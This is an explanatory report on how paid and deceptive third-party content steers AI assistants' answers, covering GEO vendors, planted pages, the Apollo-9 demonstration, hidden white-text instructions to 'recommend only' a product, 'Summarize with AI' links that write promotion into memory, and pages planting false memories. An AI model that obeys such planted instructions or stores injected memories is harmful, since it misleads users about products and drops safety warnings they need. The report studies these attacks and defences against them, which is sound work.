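# Detecting, tracing and limiting paid third-party influence on AI assistants

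## What an ad-free promise covers and what it leaves open

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary conversation, often after searching the web. People ask them what to buy and whom to hire, so businesses want to be named in the answers. A business can pay the company that runs the assistant for a mention, if that company sells advertising. It can also pay for text that the assistant is likely to read, such as a magazine article or a batch of reviews, without dealing with the assistant's provider.

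Anthropic, which makes Claude, ruled out the first arrangement on 4 February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) covered the pledge along with the company's Super Bowl commercial, in which an AI therapist gives a man bland advice about his mother and then pitches him a paid dating app. The commercial was aimed at OpenAI, which began testing ads five days after the pledge, as described in its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

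Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises that users will see no "sponsored" links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and that those responses will contain no third-party product placements "our users did not ask for". It also sets out the design principle that users, rather than advertisers, should initiate any interaction with a third party.

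Anthropic can keep the promise about links because it controls what its own interface shows. The words "did not ask for" leave room for shopping features, which the company says it will go on building, up to Claude handling a whole purchase or booking for the user. The promise about influence is harder to interpret because "advertisers" could mean only firms that pay Anthropic, in which case the company can keep its word by refusing the money. Anthropic cannot keep the promise if the word covers anyone who advertises anything, since Claude may read a blog whose author was paid by a boot maker for a glowing review. The rest of the post favours the narrow reading, as it is mostly about business models and includes, near its end, the statement that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer".

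The narrow promise is still worth having, because a provider without advertisers does not create a conflict between advertising revenue and its users' interests. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the company deploying them earns money from advertisements, and most of the models put the company ahead of the user in a range of situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at nearly double the price 83% of the time, and GPT 5.1 brought up sponsored options that disrupted a purchase 94% of the time. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

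Anthropic has extended the same policy to its directory of connectors, the outside tools that users can attach to Claude. Listing is free, and Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* rules out preferred connectors and faster reviews, though it allows for strategic partnerships that Anthropic initiates. Its Software Directory Policy also bars tools that serve advertisements or paid placements without Anthropic's written permission. Anthropic sets these rules itself and can change them, though it promised in the February post to be open about its reasons if it ever revisits the approach. So far it has not. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier and no sponsored answers in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* raises the possibility that the stock market listing and the company's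 heavy spending commitments will test that position.

OpenAI, by contrast, shows ads below ChatGPT's answers on its Free and Go plans, under a label that it changed from "Sponsored" to "Ad" by the end of June, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported over 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot alter an answer. This, too, is a promise about the provider's own conduct, and ChatGPT, like Claude, still reads whatever other people have paid to publish.

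GetCited studied 106,758 citations in AI shopping answers and found that 86% of "best product" answers cited a commercial source. Of the cited pages, 25.4% disclosed affiliate links (which earn the publisher a commission on sales) or other paid ties. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, points out that the study's author sells article placements, so he has an interest in the result. The 25.4% figure also excludes pages whose publishers were paid but did not disclose it.

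### How an assistant builds an answer

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that extends a piece of text by computing a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on a very large amount of text. If that text often mentions one brand of hiking boot alongside the word "reliable", the assistant is more likely to name that brand, even when it doesn't look anything up.

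When a user sends a question, the provider's software assembles the text that the model will continue. This text includes the provider's instructions, the conversation so far and the question. It may also include saved memory (facts and preferences that the assistant stored in earlier conversations) and plain-language descriptions of the available tools. If the model calls a search tool, it writes a query and a search engine returns candidate pages. A reranker, a second model that reorders search results, may then select a few pages or passages to add to the text. The added material is called the retrieved evidence. The model then writes its answer.

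By that point, the user's question and a third-party web page are in the same stretch of text. Providers mark the source of each part and train their models to treat the parts differently, but this is a learned tendency that can fail. When a model follows an instruction in a web page as if the user had typed it, the failure is called prompt injection. Marketers have noticed this problem. Virji (2026) warns in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* that hidden instructions already nudge assistants' choice of vendors.

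Outsiders can write to all of these inputs, though some take more effort than others. Each row below describes a third-party channel, a route by which text from anyone other than the provider or the user reaches the model.

| Input | Who normally supplies it | How an outsider's text gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, through training | Promotional text spreads widely enough to end up in the training data |
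| The question | The user | A link or button opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in |
| Saved memory | The assistant, from past conversations | A page or link leads the assistant to store a claim, which returns in later conversations |
| Tools | Software developers | A developer words a tool's description to win more calls, or sends promotion back in its results |
| Retrieved evidence | Publishers of every kind, through a search engine | Someone publishes or pays for a page, listing or review that the search returns |

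The channels differ in how quickly they can affect answers and in whether anyone reviews them. A new page can affect answers as soon as a search engine finds it, whereas text in training data can't do so until the next model. Tools in Anthropic's directory pass a review, and the directory policy requires that their descriptions match what the tools do, contain no hidden instructions and do not interfere with Claude's use of other tools. Anyone with a domain name can publish on the open web without such a review.

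### Steering as a difference in probability

Suppose an assistant recommends a boot and one of the pages it read was a paid article about that boot. Did the article cause the recommendation? Perhaps the boot is simply good and six other pages praised it. Nor does a single answer settle the matter, since the model picks its words partly by chance and the same question can bring a different brand a minute later. The sensible quantity is a difference between two probabilities:

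steering = P(brand named | everything read) − P(brand named | the same without the paid content)

The vertical bar means "given". Commercial steering is how much the assistant's chance of naming the brand changes because of content that someone produced or paid for to sell something.

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for a sturdy boot for wet ground, and the assistant reads eight pages, two of which the brand Tarnfell paid for. A tester runs the question 200 times with all eight pages, and the assistant names Tarnfell in 124 answers (62%). When the tester removes the two paid pages and runs it another 200 times, the assistant names Tarnfell in 82 answers (41%). The steering is the difference between the two rates, 21 percentage points.

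A person with a single answer that names Tarnfell therefore can't tell whether the money caused the recommendation. If the paid pages never stopped the assistant from naming the brand when it otherwise would have, about 41 of every 62 such answers would have named it anyway, so the chance that the money caused this one is roughly one in three. The tester also needs many runs. The margin of error is about 10 points either way with 200 runs on each side, but with 20 it would be about 30, which is too wide to distinguish the effect from zero.

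"The same without the paid content" also leaves some choices open. If the tester deletes the two paid pages and leaves a gap, the baseline is 41%. But a real search would have filled the gap with its ninth and tenth results, and if one of those is an honest review that favors Tarnfell, the baseline might be 47% and the steering 15 points. Refilling the gap is the better test for checking whether paid pages crowd out honest ones. The two paid pages probably make the same claims, so removing either one alone might lower the figure by only 3 points, because the other still makes those claims. A tester who checks page by page would add up 6 points of steering and miss most of the 21. Avoiding this error requires knowing that the same party paid for both pages. If the paid content is in the training data, the comparison requires a second model trained without it, which is far more expensive than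 deleting a page.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a controlled test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. With a clearly labelled drug advertisement in place, the share of responses choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% to 47.6%. These averages don't show how far any one model moved, but they do show that an ad can influence a model's recommendations even when it is labelled.

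Much of the marketing industry's data is only correlational. Scrunch found that brands appeared in 39% of AI answers when the assistant cited the vendor's own "best of" list, against 19% otherwise, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*. The list may have caused some of that gap, but assistants may also cite a vendor's list mostly on questions where the vendor is already prominent. Comparing different answers cannot separate these two explanations.

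### Optimization, undisclosed promotion and deception

A large steering figure is not proof of wrongdoing. Suppose Tarnfell publishes a clear table on its own site with the weight, price and waterproof rating of each boot, and the assistant starts to name the brand because the table shows that a boot fits the user's question. The steering figure might be 30 points, and the user is better off. Honest optimization means publishing true content, openly as the seller, in a form that an assistant can find and use. Marketers use the term generative engine optimization, or GEO, for all work that aims to get assistants to retrieve, cite or recommend content, including dishonest work.

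Promotion is undisclosed when someone pays for it and the reader has no way to know. Tarnfell might commission a paid placement in an outdoor magazine, where the article runs under a staff writer's name and doesn't mention the fee. Even if every sentence were true, the reader, human or machine, would still trust the article as an independent opinion.

Deception means the content itself misleads people about the product or about who is speaking. Examples include invented customers praising the boot, ten supposedly unconnected review sites that one agency writes, and instructions to the model in text that human visitors cannot see.

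The line between disclosed and hidden influence is not always sharp. When a vendor ranks itself first on its own website, a person who sees the web address can discount the ranking. If the assistant then writes "reviewers rank Tarnfell first", it leaves out the source of the ranking, though the vendor concealed nothing. An assistant can also omit an affiliate notice that appears at the top of a magazine page.

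Anthropic now sets a similar limit for its own customers. A new section of its rules took effect on 12 November 2026, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes it as covering deceptive activity "whether political or commercial". Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not seed the sources that AI systems draw on with material that "misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence", but they may still write pages with AI assistants in mind. Another clause forbids hiding the sponsorship of content meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers", and it is unclear whether ordinary shoppers count as decision-makers. The rules bind only people who use Claude, so an agency that builds its ten websites by hand or with another company's model has broken no agreement with Anthropic, and Claude may still read those sites.

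### The intervention problem

An ad-free provider that wants to protect its users has to deal with commercial steering in third-party content. An intervention is anything it does in response to suspected steering: removing, demoting or labelling a source, warning the user, or declining to answer. It is hard to find an intervention that catches steering, spares honest sellers, does not serve the interests of whoever applies it, and lets outsiders check that it meets these three conditions.

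The first two demands conflict. If 500 of 10,000 pages about boots are covert promotion, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest pages will flag 450 covert pages and 475 honest ones. More than half of the pages it penalises are honest. A stricter threshold would spare some of these but let more promotion through. Anthropic has recently lowered its threshold for acting against customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that the company used to act when it learned of a violation and may now act when it suspects one, though it has added warnings and limits to its penalties. That rule governs access to Claude rather than the ranking of web pages, but a provider that filters pages would face the same choice.

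Self-interest is subtler, because no filter is neutral. An assistant that excludes everything commercial relies on its weights and on what large publishers have written, which probably favours famous brands. A small workshop whose only trace online is its own website is left out. The provider may also have reason to favour its business partners. Rijo reports that Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models. Both also run enormous advertising businesses. Nothing in his account suggests that either has any say in what Claude recommends, but if they did, neither a user reading an answer nor a shop left out of it could tell.

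Publishing a filter's exact rule lets promoters write around it, but keeping the rule secret leaves a wrongly demoted seller with nothing to contest, which is why audits and appeals matter. One useful check is to run the assistant with the filter on and off, which requires no access to the rule. Suppose a rival of Tarnfell's that paid nobody appears in 30% of answers without the filter and 12% with it. The filter has then lowered the rival's chance of appearing by 18 percentage points, nearly as much as Tarnfell's payments changed Tarnfell's own chance.

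## How paid web pages change an assistant's answers

A paid page can change an answer only if the assistant's search returns the page and the model then makes use of it. The steering defined above is therefore a product of two factors:

steering = P(search returns the page) × (change in P(brand named) when it does)

Much of the apparent disagreement among studies of paid pages arises because they measure different factors. Several studies give the page directly to the model, which sets the chance of retrieving it to 1 without testing whether a real search would have found it.

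### From the order to the answer

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, traced one paid order through to an AI answer. They made up a research technique called PedoSAT and checked that neither web search engines nor ten AI search tools had any information on it. Their description included invented terms and figures, so any answer that repeated one must have drawn on their material. They then approached a GEO vendor, posing as researchers who wanted more visibility for a publication. The vendor asked which AI tools they wanted to reach, and they bought the cheapest option for $14.

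The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites, including the news portal Sohu and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. At 19:44 Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, answered a question about PedoSAT by citing one of the Sohu posts and repeating some of the made-up details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competing pages, so it doesn't show how often vendors succeed.

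After posting, the vendor could not control whether Doubao's search returned the posts or the model used them. It contributed the accounts and the knowledge of where to post (AI tools already cited four of the five sites heavily). Toutiao, a ByteDance news site, requires 1,000 followers and a record of recent readers, which no new account has, yet the vendor placed four posts there in under half an hour. The accounts had earlier posts about unrelated lines of business, so the client was partly paying to use someone else's account history.

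Liu and colleagues also surveyed 13 vendors. Nobody independent has checked the results of the vendors' services. Published starting prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month for vendors in the English-language market, and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month for the Chinese vendors.

### Why open platforms are the cheap way in

A user-generated content (UGC) platform is a site where any account holder can publish without an editor's approval. AI search tools rely on such sites a great deal. Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten tools in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of each tool's ten most-cited sites. Reddit came first for both Google's AI search and Grok, and YouTube came first for Perplexity. (The count is of sites, and some of the cited pages on them will have come from professional publishers.)

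The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 of these platforms. Fifteen had low or moderate obstacles to both, and 18 reviewed new posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder platforms to post on, because many of its communities require a record of well-received posts and their moderators readily delete posts.

A client who chooses the right site also doesn't need to buy posts in bulk. For five obscure travel destinations, the researchers published one article on a site that AI tools often cite and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any tool picked one up, and a self-hosted blog had no citations after 40 posts and a week of waiting. A small workshop with a new website is in roughly the same position as that blog, so even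 an honest seller has a reason to pay for placement elsewhere.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) that AI search strongly favours third-party articles over a brand's own pages. A magazine that assistants cite often can therefore charge advertisers for exposure in the assistants' answers as well as for access to its readers.

A paid page can influence an assistant's answers even if no person reads it. Doubao cited a Sohu post that was at most 88 minutes old, and only a crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, had to visit it first. That removes an ordinary safeguard, since people who read a bad review can complain about it or contradict it in the comments. Taking the page down doesn't immediately help either. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their planted articles after 11 days, and several tools kept citing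 them during the next four days of observation.

### Two tests on live assistants

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, staged the best-known demonstration for its consumer-rights programme of 15 March 2026. At CCTV's request, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a Chinese shopping site (China Media Project, 2026). He used it to invent a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, and to publish reviews by imaginary customers and experts. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) quotes the chatbot describing the wristband's "black hole-level battery life" and "quantum-entanglement sensors".

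Three days later, several chatbots recommended the Apollo-9 wristband. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* reports that two models listed it in reply to a plain request to recommend smart health bracelets. The request didn't name the product, which is important because sellers most want to reach shoppers who haven't heard of it. However, the reports give no count of how many times the insider asked or how often the wristband failed to appear, and a television producer has every reason to show the attempts that worked. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* reports that CCTV also accused real vendors of flooding the web with false material so that chatbots would put their clients' brands first.

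Liu and colleagues ran a more careful experiment in April. They wrote about an invented engineering concept (the "Cactus Gravity Protocol"), an invented split keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. They published one article per topic on each of nine platforms, then questioned ten AI search tools for a week. Eight of the ten cited articles on the invented concept, including all four English-language tools: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. Only three tools, all Chinese, cited the keyboard articles, and three cited the articles on programmers. Over the week, 17.5% of the responses cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

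Once a tool had begun to cite the keyboard articles, it cited them in 36.4% of its later answers but repeated their distinctive claims in only 4.7%. For the invented concept, the figures were 62.9% and 32.2%. A citation therefore doesn't show that an article influenced the answer, and a client who pays for citations may get links that have little effect on the answer's text.

A follow-up by the same team suggests that the trick can work for products as well as pure inventions. The team invented ten more things, including a toy, a bookstore and a late-night soy milk stall, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one tool's answers. Of 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. The one failure was a scented storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread. DeepSeek cited none of the planted articles in either round,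 so the results can differ greatly between assistants.

### What the model does with the page

A deep-research agent is an assistant that runs many searches and writes a long report with sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that these searches keep returning the same few pages, so running more of them may not dilute the influence of any single page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products.

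The experiment took place entirely in simulation. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents and used software to alter the search results before the agents read them. For each topic, the software added about 13 words praising an invented business to the short preview of the user-written page that came up most often. When asked about Mexican food near Austin, one agent then described Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, as "highly recommended".

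The agent Co-STORM received the altered page in 60.6% of its runs and named the invented business in 50.6% of those, or about 31% of all runs. Across the three agents, this share of all runs ranged from 22% to 37%. The results also varied by topic. Among reports whose agent had received the altered text, between 45% and 100% named an invented roadside-assistance service, depending on the agent, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency.

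These rates probably overstate the danger to someone using a current commercial product. The agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the 13 planted words made up about a third of a search preview. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues put a longer passage at the end of full Reddit threads, altering three pages per topic, and the overall rates were still 18% to 31%. They didn't test whether moderators would have removed the comments. They couldn't alter what commercial agents read, so they counted citations instead. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from platforms for user-generated content, while OpenAI's equivalent took only 0.4%. A planted Reddit comment would therefore have far less chance of influencing OpenAI's agent.

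A seller's own page can do more damage than a stray comment, if the agent reads it. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 600 shopping questions about goods such as baby monitors, office chairs and meeting-transcription software. They used ChatGPT's shopping feature to collect real candidates and sources for each question, then picked products that suited the shopper less well than the best option. For one such product at a time, they had GPT-5.5 write a truthful seller's page and misleading versions with the same layout, and they kept everything else the answering model read the same. The table gives the share of answers that put the less suitable product in the top three, averaged over the eight misleading versions designed to look like real marketing.

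| Model | Truthful seller's page | Misleading seller's page | Misleading page, with claims checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

The last column shows results when the model had to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking anything. This was the most effective of the five defences Wen and colleagues tried, but the unsuitable product still reached the top three several times as often as with a truthful page. Without a defence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, was only slightly harder to mislead, and the unsuitable product's top-three rate rose from 4.6% to 72.6%.

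A page can mislead even if every sentence on it is true. Suppose a buyer needs a feature on a program's cheapest plan, and the seller's page describes the feature at length without mentioning that only the enterprise plan has it. A version that buried limitations of this kind under a list of questions and answers put the unsuitable product in Gemma's top three 80.8% of the time. One that emphasized awards and popularity did so 79.3% of the time. Checking each sentence for accuracy could miss the problem in both. A third version, built around false claims that the product met the buyer's requirements, did slightly worse, at 75.4%.

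Gemma's answers also suggest why the defence falls short. The product made the top three in 92.8% of answers that overlooked its flaw and 58.6% of answers that recognised it, so noticing a flaw doesn't guarantee that the model will give it enough weight. Gemma's top three included at least one of the best products in 67.9% of cases, down from 71.2%. A user would often have seen a good option alongside the bad one, though frequently below it. The product in first place broke one of the buyer's firm requirements in 75.6% of cases, up from 16.9%.

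Telling Gemma to ignore any commands in its sources only lowered the rate from 79.6% to 77.4%. These pages worked mainly as evidence rather than as commands, so a defence against prompt injection would miss most of them.

### Whether rewriting a page helps

The term generative engine optimization (GEO) comes from *GEO* (2023), a paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. They took questions that each came with five web pages, had a model rewrite one page in various styles, and measured how much of the resulting answer came from that page. Adding quotations, citations and statistics helped most. The best gain was 40% in relative terms, so a page that had supplied 10% of an answer's words would then supply 14%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the claim that GEO raises visibility by 40% in general, because that figure is the maximum on one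 measure in one set-up.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of rewriting on over 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, covering retail products, video games, books, news, debates and general web questions. Rewriting a document usually did not make the model cite it earlier. Moving the document up the list that the model received had a much larger effect, which favours conventional search engine optimization.

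In tests where rivals adopted the same method, the average gain shrank as more of them did. This must eventually happen because sellers can't all move up the same ranking. If ten boot makers compete for ten places, their average rank is 5.5 whether all of them rewrite their pages or none do. Once they have all paid for rewriting, each is paying to avoid falling behind, and users don't get better boots.

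Rewriting pages had almost no effect in *C-SEO Bench* but a large effect in *SafeGEO*. The methods in *C-SEO Bench* change the tone or add supporting details without changing the product's merits, while the misleading pages in *SafeGEO* change the model's assessment of whether the product fits the buyer. This difference probably explains most of the gap, but a newer study shows that wording alone can matter when someone tunes it against the assistant itself.

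Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, built real web pages for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six products with identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One product kept its original description and reviews, and the other five had theirs rewritten, each by a different method. The product rewritten with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text according to how models rank it, came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance. The next-best method trailed by at least 56 percentage points on each assistant, so ordinary rewriting again did little.

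CORE's final revisions used rankings from ChatGPT itself, and text tuned for one model can do worse with another. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the descriptions directly as text, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often preferred the original. The assistants in the live test also received links to all six pages, so they didn't have to find the pages themselves. Kong and colleagues note that gains at the writing stage could disappear in earlier work on a full search pipeline, because the rewritten page did worse in search.

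They also checked the numbers in each rewritten description against the product's specifications. The check flagged all 80 descriptions produced by adding statistics, a technique the 2023 paper recommends. A business that tells a model to add figures to its website, without supplying any, may publish invented ones without intending to lie.

### When a paid page works

Paid pages influence an assistant's answers most when there is little else on the web about the topic. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 invented topics and asked three assistants about them 25 days later. The table shows how often the answers used or linked to the page.

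| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For ChatGPT, the age of the site made little difference once a search engine had indexed the page. Statistics, citations and an opening summary had no detectable effect on these results, but only 10 of the 56 pages lacked them, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Of the answers that used a planted page, 73% gave no warning about the source. Asking in a sceptical tone led to more warnings but did not reliably stop the assistants from using the page. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the latest.

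All of these questions mentioned the invented topic, and sellers have the same advantage whenever someone asks about a product by name. If a shopper asks an assistant whether a Tarnfell boot is reliable, Tarnfell may have written or paid for most of the pages that a search can find. The same may be true of a new product or a small local service. There is good evidence from several commercial assistants that paid pages change the answers to such questions.

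Answers to "Which boots should I buy?" are harder to influence, because every rival has pages too. The evidence that a bought page can work here is more limited, and consists mainly of CCTV's demonstration and the simulated Reddit comments. In the simulation, the comments were added to pages that the search was already returning. The realistic options for a client in a crowded market are probably similar, such as a comment in a popular thread or an article in a publication that assistants already cite, because a new page on an unknown site would first have to outrank everyone else's.

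A successful placement may not last. PPC Land has reported that ChatGPT replaces 74% of the sources it cites from one week to the next, and Google's AI Mode replaces 56%. A client who wants to stay in the answers may therefore have to keep paying. Every vendor in the survey by Liu and colleagues that published a price charged by the month, quarter or year.

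## Hidden instructions, saved memory and descriptions written for agents

The misleading pages in *SafeGEO* influenced models mainly through the evidence they presented, so telling a model to ignore commands in its sources helped little. Other promotional text does contain commands telling an assistant to remember a company or recommend only one camera, and its writers often hide it from human visitors. Sellers also write for agents, language models that act by calling tools, for example to search a shop or send a payment. An agent chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, which its user will probably never see.

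### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in, because most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. The prompt should only request a summary, but some companies also use it to ask the assistant to remember them as a trusted source on their subject.

If the assistant complies, it stores that sentence in saved memory alongside things the user told it, such as a shoe size or a nut allergy. It can then use the sentence in any later conversation where it seems relevant, even weeks after the user closed the page. By then the model treats it as the user's own preference, and the user has probably forgotten the button.

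In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to write promotion into an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions to treat a company as an authority or a source to cite, but the most aggressive ones put a whole sales pitch into memory, including product features. The researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools that a website owner can use just by installing a plugin. The tools include a code package called CiteMET, whose promoters advertise the technique as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

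Microsoft counted attempts and gave no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request or how many later answers changed. It noted that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked. It is also unclear how many emails contained the fifty distinct prompts. The sample omits buttons on websites that nobody linked to by email.

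The missing figures matter because a saved memory changes an answer only at the end of a chain:

steering = P(memory saved) × P(memory retrieved, once saved) × (change in P(brand named) when retrieved)

Suppose Tarnfell's button saves its sentence for half the people who click it. The assistant retrieves the sentence in 80% of those people's later conversations about boots, and retrieval raises the chance of naming Tarnfell by 20 percentage points. The average effect across everyone who clicked is 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 points. But saving happens once per person, so half of those who clicked are unaffected. For the other half, the chance of the assistant naming Tarnfell rises by an average of 16 points every time they ask about boots, until they delete the entry. A paid article, by contrast, has to rank in the search results again for each question.

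The standard defence against prompt injection is to separate the user's instructions from outside content, and Microsoft lists this among Copilot's protections. This defence works poorly against links that pre-fill a prompt, because the marketer's request arrives in the box where the user normally types. The model will treat it as the user's own unless the provider's software marks prompts that came from a link.

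Microsoft published queries that a company's security team can run on email and chat messages to find suspicious links before anyone clicks on them. The queries look for links to AI assistants with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the prompt. This works only as long as marketers use the same few phrases, which they could reword. People using an assistant at home have no security team, and Microsoft advises them to check where a link leads before clicking on it.

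Asking the user before saving a memory is a more direct remedy. A person who wanted a summary of a blog post will be surprised when the assistant asks whether to remember the blog as an authority on finance. However, people who see such questions every day may stop reading them. A visible list of memories helps after one has been saved. Copilot users can view their saved memories, delete single entries or turn the feature off, but they have to think to look and then recognise the entry that doesn't belong.

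### Pages that plant false memories

A web page, document or email can also carry the request to save a memory, which takes effect when the user asks the assistant to read it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this with 700 pairs of a realistic document and a false memory about the user. Over many rounds, one model wrote wording to carry the false memory and another criticised its failures. From the best candidates, the researchers chose the wording that succeeded most often on assistants they had not used in the search. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. The attack worked much less often on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeding on 15 of the 200 pairs that aimed to change what the assistant does with its tools.

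Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated that, when a separate program managed the memory, false memories were saved, retrieved and used in 41% to 74% of their tests of conversational behaviour. In one of their examples, a marketing page makes an assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drinks. However, the tests covered many kinds of false belief and preference, so these are not success rates for brand promotion. Some of the defences they tried reduced the number of false memories, but the protection did not hold across models or against an attacker who adapted to it. A separate memory program makes defence harder because it may process a conversation after the assistant has already read the page.

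Less refined wording can also work. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) added one visible line to a local news article, telling AI assistants that the user wants very short answers without warnings, and had five models summarise the article. Each model then wrote memory notes and later answered an unrelated question with those notes in view. The table shows how often the models saved a preference for brevity, and how much the line raised the share of later answers that left out something critical.

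| Model | Saved a preference for brevity | Rise in answers missing a critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 71 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 77 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 65% | 23 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | 0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | −1 point (within the margin of error) |

The 65% figure for GLM overstates the line's effect. The user had asked for a two-line summary, so GLM also saved a preference for brevity in 45% of the runs without the line. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. Gemini's complete answer was "Under an eave or awning", with no mention of carbon monoxide.

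The planted line named no brand, but a seller could still benefit from it, because an assistant that stops giving warnings also stops mentioning a product's drawbacks. A user who checked the memory list would find only a harmless-looking note about short answers. The line also made some models choose for the user. On questions that depend on personal priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy, DeepSeek named an option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of answers and Gemini in 80%. Neither model did this with neutral memory.

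One remedy is to have the model list the points a user must know before it looks at the user's stored profile. Cahyono tested this with a profile of an anxious user who likes brevity, combined with a request to keep things simple. The share of answers that made the choice for the user fell from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 40% to zero for Claude Haiku 5.5. An assistant could similarly draw up a shortlist of products before it reads any stored brand preference, though Cahyono's scenarios didn't include one.

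Attackers can also target memory that holds information about products rather than the user. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes an earlier attack, DrunkAgent, on recommendation systems in which an agent represents each product and keeps notes on it. An instruction in the seller's product description makes the agent store a slogan, which then promotes the product in later recommendations.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

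In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr introduced the preference manipulation attack, in which a seller writes a page or tool description to make a model choose the seller's product over competitors' products. They put 50 pages about invented products on their own domain. Some pages contained an instruction, in tiny white letters, to recommend only the product on that page. When Bing Copilot chose between invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the hidden text raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. The real cameras' rate was 57.9%.

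For most of these tests, the researchers told the assistant to search their domain, which skips the hard step of getting the assistant to find the page itself. The exception used their own laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well. They added a footnote claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab's work, and Perplexity repeated the claim when asked an ordinary question about the lab.

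An instruction on one page can also promote a product on someone else's page. In a test with invented news sites, an instruction on one site made Bing cite only a second site. This worked at most 25% of the time, far less often than an instruction on the promoted page. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page that contained the instruction, so a user who opened every link in the answer would not have found it.

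Nestaas and colleagues then tested several attacks at once, varying how many of four competing listings contained instructions. A seller always did better by adding an instruction, whatever the others did. But as more sellers did so, all of them ended up with fewer recommendations than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. When sellers rewrite their pages to rank higher, one seller's loss is another's gain. Here the total number of recommendations fell, because Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after reading several competing instructions.

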